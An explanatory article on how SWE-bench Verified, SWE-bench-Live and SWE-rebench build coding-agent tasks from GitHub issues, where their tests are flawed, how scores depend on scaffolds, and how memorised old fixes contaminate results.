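# SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live and the contamination of coding benchmarks by older issues

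## How a resolved GitHub issue becomes a test for a coding agent

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live are benchmarks for coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, running and editing software. Both take their tasks from problems that were reported in open-source projects and later fixed by a developer. They differ mainly in the age of their tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that dates from 2024, and the fixes have been public online for years. SWE-bench-Live keeps adding recent problems, which it collects automatically. When a model does better on the old tasks than on the new ones, the old tasks may be easier, or its training data may have included the answers. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a task consists of and what a score measures.

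Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing software. A repository is a project's code and its history of changes. A commit is one recorded change in that history, and its identifier also identifies the state of the code at that point. An issue is a ticket, typically a bug report or feature request. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which the project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results against the expected ones. A good pull request for a bug fixes the code and adds a test that would have caught the bug, and SWE-bench depends on pull requests that do both.

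### From pull request to instance

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the algebra system SymPy. They downloaded all 93,139 pull requests from these projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved at least one issue (a script looked for phrases such as "fixes #24") and that changed test files. This left 11,407 candidates.

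For the last filter, Jimenez and colleagues installed each candidate's project as it stood before the pull request, added only the new tests and ran them. Then they added the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. At least one test had to fail the first time and pass the second. They threw out candidates that would not install and those whose first run produced errors typical of a missing name. Such a test usually calls a function that the fix itself introduced, and nobody can guess an arbitrary name from a bug report. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests. More than half come from Django (850) and SymPy (386), while only 11 come from the small web framework Flask.

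Each of these tasks, called an instance, consists of an issue text, the repository as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests. A script splits the pull request's patch, a text file that lists lines to add and delete, into two parts. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch. Everything else becomes the gold patch, the code change that the developers merged, which serves as the reference solution. The median instance has an issue of 140 words and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. Its gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, so much of the work is finding those lines.

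### One instance from start to score

SWE-bench names each instance after the repository's owner, the repository and the pull request number, as in django__django-11451. A Django site can check a visitor's login credentials through several "authentication backends". Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, pointed out that the default backend does unnecessary work when the credentials belong to another backend. Even without a username, it searches the database for a user and then runs the password hasher, a slow calculation. This report is a ticket on Django's own tracker rather than a GitHub issue, but it links to pull request 11451 on GitHub. Augustin filed it on 8 June 2019 and included a proposed fix. The fix was merged two days later.

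The agent receives the issue text, along with a copy of Django from just before the pull request. It does not receive the gold patch, the tests or the discussion around the pull request. It can search the code, edit it and, in most set-ups, run it. When it has finished it hands in a patch. The gold patch for this instance, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, adds two lines to the function `authenticate`:

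```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The grading program resets Django to its earlier state, installs it, applies the hidden test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the tests. If the agent's patch does not apply, even after an automatic clean-up, the instance counts as a failure. Otherwise, the result depends on two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so they check whether the agent fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times and check whether the agent's patch broke anything that used to work. A typical instance has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

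An example of such a test for the Django instance appears in *test_auth_backends.py*, which the Linux distribution Debian publishes from a later Django release. The test `test_authentication_without_credentials` tries to log in with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password. Each attempt must trigger no database queries and no runs of the hasher. Django would fail this test without the two lines and passes with them.

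This small fix is easy to get wrong. The ticket's title mentions only the username. An agent that follows the title and returns early only when the username is missing fails the attempt with a username and no password, which still reaches the database. The two lines of the gold patch also have to be in the right place. Some sites identify people by e-mail address, and their code may pass the address to `authenticate` as `email` instead of `username`. Django copies it into the username variable just above the patch. If the patch came before that step, the function would reject the call, and a test in the same file that logs in this way would fail. An agent that reads the complaint about the hasher too broadly and deletes the call to it breaks `test_authentication_timing`, which requires one run of the hasher whether or not the user exists. Django has this rule so that response times do not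 reveal which usernames are real.

Every test on both lists has to pass, and nobody reads the patch itself. A partial fix gets no credit, and neither does a correct fix that breaks something else.

### What a score measures

The score of an agent is its resolved rate:

resolved rate = 100% × (instances on which all required tests pass) ÷ (all instances in the benchmark)

An instance that the agent skips counts as unresolved and is still included in the total number of instances. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 instances of Verified as the part of SWE-bench that human reviewers had found sound. Each instance resolved or missed changes the score on Verified by 0.2 percentage points.

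The resolved rate is called pass@1 when each instance gets a single attempt. Pass@5 would count an instance as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. According to SWE-bench, the full Verified leaderboard also includes "multi-rollout" systems, which make several attempts at a problem before choosing one patch to submit.

An agent's score depends on many choices besides the language model. A model by itself cannot open a file. It needs a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, prompts and limits and so makes it an agent. The experiments of 2023 had almost no scaffold. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick out files, and the model had to write its patch from those files in one attempt. In almost half of the instances, the search, with room for 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of context, found none of the files that the gold patch edits. Claude 2, the best model in that first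 round, resolved 1.96% of the instances, and the search accounts for a good part of that low score.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed the public leaderboard submissions for SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, appears in nine scaffolds. It resolved 168 of the 500 instances in the weakest scaffold and 317 in the strongest, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard, across all models and scaffolds, span 8.8 points.

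The range probably overstates the effect of changing the scaffold alone, because these were not controlled experiments. Teams submitted at different dates and tuned their scaffolds to the models they had chosen. The software company EPAM entered its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and resolved 198, 277 and 314 instances, so even the names of the model and scaffold don't fully identify the system tested. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) estimated the contribution of each from 35 Verified runs, after leaving out any model or scaffold that appeared in only one pairing. The model accounts for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. These estimates are imprecise because the sample is so small, and the interval for the scaffold's share extends from 2% to 39%.

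The interaction between model and scaffold has a small effect on scores, but it makes it harder to rank models. In Bulut's comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with EPAM's agent, but GPT-4o resolved only 26% of issues with that agent and 38% to 39% with two others. Liu and colleagues conclude from such reversals that no fixed correction per scaffold can recover a ranking of the models. Bulut finds, however, that adding a model effect to a scaffold effect predicts an untried pairing's score on Verified to within about 7 points, which is accurate enough to place an agent roughly but not to rank the top thirty.

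Newer models may depend less on their scaffolds. A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% on Verified in a minimal scaffold and 76.2% in Google's own. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers a different and newer set of tasks, three recent open-weight models attempted the same 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold mainly affected how many tokens the models used. One of them, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

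The SWE-bench team runs every model in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. The team warns that results from versions 1.x and 2.x of that scaffold are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified instances, in a scaffold that it upgraded substantially in February 2026. A score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so anyone who compares a Verified score with a SWE-bench-Live score has to check that both are the same. Otherwise, the difference may have nothing to do with the age of the issues.

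### The answers were public first

Verified is a static benchmark, meaning its instances do not change after release. Jimenez and colleagues already saw this as a weakness in 2023. Because their collection procedure needs little human labour, they proposed to keep extending SWE-bench and to test models on issues created after the models were trained. A benchmark that adds recent instances on a schedule is called a live benchmark. It relies on each model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which the developer says the training data contains little or nothing.

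Every instance in the original SWE-bench, and therefore in Verified, dates from 2023 or earlier, and many are much older. Everything that the grading program hides from an agent working on django-11451 has been public since June 2019. The ticket, with its suggested fix, is on Django's tracker and in a mailing-list archive, and the pull request is on GitHub. Later releases of Django, copies of which Debian hosts, contain both the two-line fix and the test. Since 2023, the issue, gold patch and tests have also been available together in one downloadable file.

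The tests and the gold patch are hidden only while the agent works. Most current models finished training years after these issues, fixes and tests went online, and passing every test doesn't show whether the agent worked out the patch or had seen it before. When OpenAI released Verified, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. By 2026, it had got GPT-5.2 to produce the Django fix from a short hint.

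## What human checking adds to a benchmark, and what it misses

In SWE-bench Verified, "verified" means that experienced developers judged the issue clear enough to work from and the tests fair enough to accept a correct fix. It doesn't mean that models have never seen the instance. In 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and the review addressed its finding that some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons that had little to do with skill.

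Its example was scikit-learn-14520. A user of this machine-learning library noticed that a text-processing class accepts an option named `copy` but ignores it, and asked whether he was missing something. The maintainers decided to phase out the option and worked out the wording of the warning while discussing the pull request. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exactly that wording. An agent fails the test if it makes the option work, or if it guesses the maintainers' decision but phrases the warning differently.

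### How OpenAI chose the 500

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 instances, a random sample of the original benchmark. The developers didn't need to know the projects beforehand, but they had to pass a test based on 50 instances that OpenAI's engineers had labelled themselves. Three developers independently reviewed each instance and answered two questions on a scale from 0 to 3:

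- Is the issue so underspecified that it would be unfair to test on it?
- Do the fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions?

Reviewers scored each instance from 0 to 3 on two questions. A 0 or 1 meant no problem or a minor one, and a 2 or 3 meant the instance should be removed. Reviewers also estimated how long the fix would take a developer, and they could describe any other major problem in their own words. One instance that scored 0 on both questions concerns a SymPy function that crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue includes the expression, and the test runs the function on it and checks the result.

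OpenAI used only the most severe of the three labels, so a single reviewer could remove an instance. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the instances for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other problems eliminated 68.3% of the instances. OpenAI said that the filter was probably too strict. From the roughly 540 instances left, it kept as many as possible of those expected to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

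The reviewers often disagreed, especially about the tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses their labels to evaluate an automatic checker, keeping only the instances on which all the reviewers agreed. After further cleaning to remove labelling errors, 1,076 instances remain for the question about the issue and only 833 for the question about the tests. Judging the tests is harder because reviewers have to imagine fixes that nobody has written and work out whether they would pass the tests. Reviewing each instance also takes about an hour and costs about $100.

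Checking changed the mix of tasks as well as their quality. The reviewers estimated that about 377 of the 1,699 original instances (22%) would take more than an hour to fix. Verified includes only 45 of these, about one in eight, but more than one in three of the quicker ones. A longer fix involves more decisions, so there are more points at which the tests might accept only one choice. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that 39% of Verified instances should take under 15 minutes and 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three should take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. In a small trial that Brand and Denain cite, engineers fixed four of the "under 15 minutes" issues in 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

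The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. An easier mix of tasks explains part of the rise. But scores also rose within groups of similar estimated difficulty, as you would expect if reviewers had removed impossible tasks from each group. The drawback, as Brand and Denain point out, is that the remaining issues are unusually clear, while much of an engineer's work starts from vague ones.

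Verified also draws heavily on a few projects. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) count 231 instances from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from the documentation tool Sphinx, 34 from matplotlib and 32 from scikit-learn. The other seven projects share the remaining 84. Django's share grew from 37% of the original benchmark to 46% of Verified. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and the oldest were about twelve years old when Brand and Denain examined them in 2025. The people who screened issues for Verified were not asked to consider an issue's age or how widely it had been discussed, so a well-known Django bug could pass as easily as an obscure one.

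### Narrow and wide tests

By February 2026 the best score on Verified had risen by only six percentage points in six months, to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI examined the 138 instances that its reasoning model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each instance, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 instances (59.4%). OpenAI judged that these flaws made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human.

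The largest group, 35.5% of the audited instances, had narrow tests. A narrow test rejects correct fixes because it demands an implementation detail that the issue never states. In pylint-4551, a user of the code checker pylint asks for a change to pyreverse, its tool for drawing diagrams of the classes in a program. Python programmers can annotate a variable with its intended type, and the user wants these annotations to appear in the diagrams. The developer who made the change wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the new test file begins by importing it:

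```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't mention that name. An agent can read the annotations correctly and draw the right diagram without writing a function with that name. Python then stops at the import line, so none of the tests in the file run, including any that check only the diagram. The automatic filter of 2023 was supposed to remove instances with missing-name errors, but it missed this one, and so did three human reviewers after it.

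Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check behaviour not described in the issue. In the instance sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, because both remainders are zero. The issue describes a bug where the function misses this solution, for instance when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. An agent can fix this with one extra check. But the original pull request resolved three issues at once and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the agent receives the text of only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

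The remaining 5.1% had other problems. In 2024 the reviewers had to imagine correct fixes that the tests would reject, but by 2026 strong agents were writing many such fixes.

### How much of the benchmark is flawed

OpenAI chose the 138 instances because a model struggled with them, and flawed tests are one reason a model might struggle. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) rightly warns against applying the 59.4% flaw rate to the whole benchmark. The audit does give a minimum, however, because the 82 flawed instances would make up 16.4% of Verified even if the other 362 were all sound.

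That is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. They started from 85 instances that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved, examined 40 and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Including instances that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised it to 10%. They described their standard as deliberately strict, and rejected one instance because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI's engineers still found a higher rate of flaws in a set that should have contained fewer unsolvable instances, perhaps because six engineers and a second team noticed more problems.

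Brand and Denain's estimate also has a weakness, because it treats an instance as sound if at least three of the five submissions solved it. An agent can pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering the missing detail. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page without explaining the label, and it still repeats the estimate of 5% to 10%. It leaves 16 instances out of its own runs because they don't run reliably on its machines. Typically, a test needs network access or a project needs incompatible software. A reviewer who only reads the issue and the tests could easily miss such problems.

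Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge all 500 instances. They gave each model the issue and the tests, but not the repository or the gold patch. They asked it to imagine competent developers who each write a correct fix from the issue, and to rate from 1 to 4 whether every such fix would pass the fail-to-pass tests. A 3 or 4 meant that some reasonable fix would fail. The study flagged an instance only if both models gave it at least a 3.

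To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu tested them on instances with known answers. The judges flagged 89% of those that earlier human reviews had found too strict, and 4% of those that reviewers had approved and nearly all the top agents had solved. In Verified, they flagged 117 instances, or 23%. If the same error rates applied there, the misses and false alarms would roughly cancel out. But the instances with known answers were clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones. Some of the 117 may also have problems that the 2024 reviewers noticed but considered minor, since a label of 1 didn't remove an instance.

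The judges flagged harder instances more often. The table shows the rates by the original time estimates, with the average resolved rates of the top 30 leaderboard submissions. (OpenAI counts 196 instances in the easiest group, two more than Aggarwal and Hu.)

| Estimated time to fix | Instances | Flagged | Resolved rate if flagged | Resolved rate if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
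| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

The judges might have flagged instances that are hard for reasons other than unfair tests, which would also explain a low resolved rate. To check this, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches for flagged instances from the top 30 submissions, all of which had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen those tests wherever they required something the issue left open. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the gold patch. With these tests, 61% of the patches passed.

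Loosening tests lets more patches pass even when the original tests were fair. Aggarwal and Hu measured this on 79 instances that neither judge had flagged, by forcing the model to loosen one requirement in each. Of the patches that had failed, 29% then passed, most of them from five instances. When the model was allowed to leave the tests unchanged, it did so for all 79. This is good evidence that the flags identify a real problem, but it is not fully independent, because the model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges.

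Another pylint instance, pylint-4661, has a faulty test that is hard to repair. A user asks pylint to stop storing its data in a hidden folder of the home directory and to follow a standard that specifies `~/.local/share`. The test requires the cache directory instead, so an agent that does what the user asked fails. None of the top 30 submissions resolved this instance. With the loosened test, all 30 patches passed, but so would a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which the user never suggested.

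If every patch that passed a loosened test counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 instances, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits, but the largest and smallest differ by 5.4 points, more than half of the 8.6 points that separate the first submission from the last.

### Wrong patches that pass

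The 2024 reviewers had a scale for tests that reject good fixes, but they could report tests that accept bad ones only as "other" problems. Several groups have since looked for bad fixes among the patches that passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and found that one in five "solved" patches from the top 30 agents was wrong. An audit in *SWE-Proof* (2026) overturned 26.8% of passing patches under a stricter standard, which required a patch to behave like the gold patch on inputs that the tests don't cover. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review passing patches as they would any contribution, and found that they would have rejected about half.

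These rates measure different things, and a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style. But they all suggest that scores on Verified are too high, while narrow and wide tests have the opposite effect. Subtracting one error from the other would not correct a score, because the two errors affect different instances and agents.

### Why an unstated name rewards memory

To pass a narrow test, an agent must write a correct fix that also matches some arbitrary choice the original developer made. Skill helps with writing a correct fix, but to match the developer's choice, the agent has to guess, find a clue in the repository or remember the original fix.

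Suppose that two models each write a correct fix 90% of the time, but only one has memorized the name that a narrow test requires. The other happens to use that name in one of every ten correct fixes. Both models pass a fair test 90% of the time. On the narrow test, the model that has memorized the name still passes 90% of the time, while the other passes 9% of the time. The gap of 81 percentage points comes entirely from memorization. Wide tests have a similar effect, because a model that has memorized the SymPy pull request can draw on it for the two issues that the description leaves out.

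*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measured how much knowing details of the fix helps models on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which OpenAI has since judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. The study used 68 instances in which the fix and the tests depend on the same new names. DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 7 of them without hints, 15 when given the names, and 20 when also told where each item belongs and what inputs it takes. The stronger GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 38 without hints, 37 with the names alone, and 50 with the fuller hints. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the fuller hints clearly helped both models, and a model that remembers the fix already has the information they contain.

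OpenAI found GPT-5.2 using such knowledge on django-14725, where the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django's `edit_only` parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django added it in version 4.1, in the change that the model was supposed to write.

A model can guess correctly without having memorized the answer. The import line in pylint-4551 also contains `get_visibility`, and a programmer who follows that pattern could well arrive at `get_annotation`. Aggarwal and Hu found four instances in which the tests require details such as an exact error message or the order of a list, and nearly all the top submissions pass anyway. They infer that agents tend to make the choices the tests require, but memorization would produce the same result. To distinguish the two explanations, they propose asking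 models of different ages to supply the missing details from the issue, both with and without access to the repository.

Agents at the top of the leaderboard could gain the most from remembering fixes. The judges flagged 5% of the instances that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions resolve, and 85% of those that none of the 30 resolves. An agent that already solves nearly all the fair instances can gain many more points only on the unfair ones, where having seen the fix helps most.

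## How a live benchmark collects recent issues

If models have memorized old fixes, the obvious remedy is to keep collecting new issues to test them on. The kind of manual review used for SWE-bench Verified is too slow and expensive for that, and someone must also install each project so that its tests run. SWE-bench-Live, which a team at Microsoft maintains, automates nearly all of this work with scripts and language models. In principle this provides a steady supply of recent instances, but they can enter the benchmark without anyone having read them.

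### Choosing projects and issues

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) began with Python, as SWE-bench did. In April 2025 the researchers searched GitHub for projects with Python as the main language and more than 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The search returned 8,577 projects, and the researchers kept the 3,316 that had more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks (copies that other people make to work on the code) and at least 60% of their code in Python. Of these, 2,609 had a valid open-source licence.

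Next, SWE-bench-Live searched these projects for issues that a pull request had resolved. It reused SWE-bench's phrase-matching script and added rules from a later project, SWE-Fixer, because phrases alone are unreliable. As in SWE-bench, the pull request had to change the project's tests. A new condition required the issue to be from January 2024 or later.

The first release of SWE-bench-Live contained 1,319 instances from 93 projects. The largest sources were the package manager Conan (136 instances); cfn-lint, which checks configuration files for Amazon's cloud (102); and matplotlib (85). The top five projects supplied a third of the instances, compared with 83% in SWE-bench Verified.

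Eight of the twelve SWE-bench projects appear in this release, with 216 instances between them. Django, which supplies 46% of Verified's instances, doesn't appear, probably because it keeps its bug reports on its own tracker, so a search for GitHub issues finds none. Researchers can therefore compare old and new issues from the same project for matplotlib or pylint, but not for Django.

### Building an environment for each instance

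A project's tests can run only after someone has installed the project and the libraries it needs. Zhang and colleagues call this the most labour-intensive step in building such a benchmark. It took more than 200 hours for SWE-Gym, an earlier dataset. For SWE-bench, people prepared one environment for each version of a project, but two commits from the same version can need different libraries.

Zhang and colleagues wrote RepoLaunch, a language-model agent that prepares a separate environment for every instance. It works inside a Docker container, an isolated system that people can copy from one machine to another, and it follows five steps:

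1. RepoLaunch picks out the files most likely to explain the installation, such as the project's README and the configuration of its automatic tests.
2. It uses them to choose a base image, a ready-made starting point such as a system with Python 3.11, and starts a container from it.
3. A set-up agent types commands into the container, reads the output and tries again until the test suite runs. It can search the web or the project's issue tracker for help.
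4. A second agent works out the right test command and runs it. If tests fail, it sends the results back to the set-up agent.
5. Once the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container as an image that others can reuse.

Older code often fails at step 3 because its developers never specified which versions of the libraries it needs. In February 2024, installing NumPy, a library for numerical work, without specifying a version gave version 1.26. A year later it gave version 2, which had dropped functions that older code used. Zhang and colleagues put a filter between pip, Python's installation program, and the index from which pip downloads packages, so that pip can install only versions that existed on the date of the instance's commit.

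*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the agent that handles more languages. By default, the agent has no file-editing tool, because it might fix the bug that the benchmark needs while trying to make tests pass.

SWE-bench-Live's developers tested RepoLaunch on 152 instances from older benchmarks, whose fail-to-pass tests people had already confirmed. RepoLaunch built 120 of the projects and recovered fail-to-pass tests for 98. SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent, built 95 and recovered tests for 48. So even RepoLaunch lost about a third of the valid instances.

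Li and colleagues set a time limit of 30 minutes, and running out of time or memory accounted for 61% of the failed builds in C and C++. Some projects in other languages failed because they needed a database server or a key to an outside service. An automatically built benchmark will therefore tend to over-represent projects that install easily and finish their tests quickly on one machine. Bugs in these projects may or may not be easier to fix.

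### Running the tests before and after the fix

The last step compares the project's test results before and after applying the gold patch. An instance must have at least one fail-to-pass test, since otherwise there is no evidence that the patch fixed anything. Zhang and colleagues repeat the comparison several times and discard instances whose results vary.

Repeating the test runs is important because each instance has so many tests. SWE-bench-Live instances have a median of one fail-to-pass test and 1,865 pass-to-pass tests, while a typical SWE-bench instance has 51 pass-to-pass tests. If each test failed at random once in 10,000 runs, a correct patch would fail about 0.5% of the time with 51 tests and 17% of the time with 1,865.

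However, test runs can't reveal an unfair test. The pylint instance whose tests import `get_annotation` would pass this check, because those tests crash before the gold patch is applied and pass afterwards. Jimenez and colleagues tried to discard instances with missing-name errors, but Zhang and colleagues count a test that crashes as a failing test, so their fail-to-pass rule doesn't exclude such cases.

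### Growth and new languages

The Python set grew quickly in 2025. In June it had 1,565 instances from 164 projects, according to SWE-bench-Live's site. The version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reports 1,890 instances from 223 projects.

The project then moved beyond Python. According to the GitHub page for Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live*, the team released MultiLang, which covers C and C++, C#, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, Go, and Rust, on 10 January 2026 and a set of Windows-specific issues on 8 March. Li and colleagues report that by November 2026 MultiLang had 1,077 instances from 431 projects and the Windows set had 65 instances. They say that a shortage of computing power kept the sets from being larger. Preparing one instance with RepoLaunch cost about $1.70 in model fees on average, but many candidates drop out along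 the way, and the Windows set started with 600.

For these newer sets, Li and colleagues added a check like the one human reviewers did for Verified. Before RepoLaunch starts, GPT-5 looks for tests with requirements missing from the issue and for issues that give away the solution. Li and colleagues cite a precision of 92% for this kind of screening, measured against the human labels from SWE-bench Verified. Precision is the share of the model's positive verdicts that match the human ones, so it doesn't count cases the model missed. The human labels are also imperfect, since OpenAI later found serious flaws in many instances that the reviewers had approved.

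The check matters most in compiled languages, where a compiler must translate all the code before any of it can run. If a new test calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the translation can fail and prevent the project's other tests from running. Li and colleagues count every test that is missing for this reason and passes after the gold patch as a fail-to-pass test. As they argue, such tests still check whether the code is correct, but the list of tests doesn't show whether the issue named the function, so the benchmark relies on GPT-5 to detect this.

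### How a live benchmark goes stale

Adding recent issues makes scores harder to compare. If one model resolves 20% of the spring issues and another resolves 25% of the autumn issues, the second model may be better, or the autumn issues may be easier. Testing every old model on each new batch would solve this, but it costs money, and developers withdraw old models.

The SWE-bench-Live team froze two of its splits, lite and verified. The lite split, which the public leaderboard uses, has 300 instances, 50 for each month from October 2024 to March 2025. The full split contains all the instances. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it would add 50 issues a month to the test split and leave lite and verified unchanged, to keep comparisons fair and testing affordable. A score on lite or verified therefore comes from a static benchmark.

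The name of SWE-bench-Live's verified split is also confusing. Microsoft created the split in July 2025 by having a language model filter the full dataset. It contains 500 instances, the same number as SWE-bench Verified, but no panel of developers reviewed them. The two sets can't overlap, because the issues in "Live-Verified" date from July 2024 to April 2025 and those in SWE-bench Verified from 2023 or earlier. A result on "Live-Verified" therefore doesn't directly measure performance on SWE-bench Verified.

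The frozen splits became outdated within months. On 4 December 2025, Microsoft published results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and warned that Claude might have seen the answers, because its knowledge cutoff was July 2025. The newest issues are from March 2025 in the lite split and April 2025 in the verified split, so every issue in both predates that cutoff. Claude could therefore have learned some of the fixes, though the dates don't prove that it did.

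SWE-bench-Live's Python set, which was supposed to keep growing, also stalled. In March 2026, the team still promised "continuous monthly updates" on the dataset page, but the Python set had last changed on 18 September 2025, when it covered issues up to August. The page listed about 3,690 rows, nearly twice the 1,890 instances in the NeurIPS paper, presumably because many instances appear in more than one split. Meanwhile, the team was expanding MultiLang, which covers other languages and grew from 413 rows in March to 1,077 instances by November. Someone looking for recent issues to test a new model on in 2026 would have been more likely to find them in Java or Rust than in Python, the only language in SWE-bench Verified.

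SWE-bench-Live's evaluation program accepts a first and a last month, so users can select only issues newer than a model's cutoff. A narrower range leaves fewer instances, and users can't select issues from months that nobody has collected.

Some instances also stop working. A Docker image preserves the installed software but not the current date or the websites that a test contacts, so a test that relies on either can start to fail. Repeating the test runs when an instance is created won't catch a problem that appears a year later. Microsoft says users have reported such instances, and advises running all the gold patches three times before an evaluation. If a gold patch fails, the instance is invalid on that machine, and the user may leave it out of the total.

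Removing instances that no longer work is sensible, but it means two teams can calculate the resolved rate from different totals. Suppose an agent resolves 60 of the 300 lite instances, or 20%. If another team removes 30 unresolved instances because they no longer work, the same 60 successes give a score of 22.2%. A published score is hard to interpret without a list of the instances the team used.

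### How SWE-rebench handles the same problems

Nebius, a cloud-computing company, runs another live benchmark, SWE-rebench, which collects instances in much the same way, but Nebius does all the testing itself. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 mostly Python projects. Among other criteria, each pull request had to resolve an issue, change the tests and have a gold patch that touches no more than 15 files. They also excluded pull requests linked to several issues, which would have removed the SymPy instance with the wide tests. About 153,400 candidates remained.

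Badertdinov and colleagues install projects with a method that needs less computing power than RepoLaunch but fails more often. A language model reads the installation files and writes up to three recipes, which a script tries. If a recipe fails, the model gets the error messages and revises it. This worked for at least one instance in 31% of the projects. They also tried an agent that works interactively, as RepoLaunch does. It sometimes did better but needed far more computing power. They had so many candidates that, despite the failures, they ended up with 21,336 instances from 3,468 projects.

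For quality control, SWE-rebench trained a language model on the human labels from SWE-bench Verified to predict whether an issue is clear, whether its tests are fair and whether the fix would take more than an hour. On 413 held-out examples, the model was right about the fairness of the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It was right about the clarity of the issue 79% of the time, slightly below the 80% for always giving the more common answer. The model's labels are a weak substitute for human review. SWE-rebench acknowledges that some of its problems may be badly described or impossible to solve, and that scores may be lower than on Verified for this reason.

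Most of the 21,336 instances are meant for training agents. The benchmark itself began with 294 instances from 169 projects. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 Python instances by June 2026, divided into monthly splits.

The Nebius team runs every model in the same scaffold, a simple loop in which the model writes down its reasoning, gives a command and reads the result. Each model gets the same instructions and 128,000 tokens of context, or the model's maximum if that is lower. Using one scaffold removes most of the uncertainty that differing scaffolds add to the full Verified leaderboard, though some models might do better in a scaffold designed for them. The team runs each model five times and reports the average, pass@5 and the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if they repeated the runs.

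Visitors to the SWE-rebench leaderboard can see how models did on issues from a chosen period. SWE-rebench highlights a result in red if that period includes issues created before the model's release. This is stricter than using the knowledge cutoff. If a model has a July cutoff and an October release, an issue from August would count as new under the cutoff rule, but SWE-rebench would still mark a result that includes it. The release-date rule also doesn't depend on what a developer says about its training data, because release dates are public.

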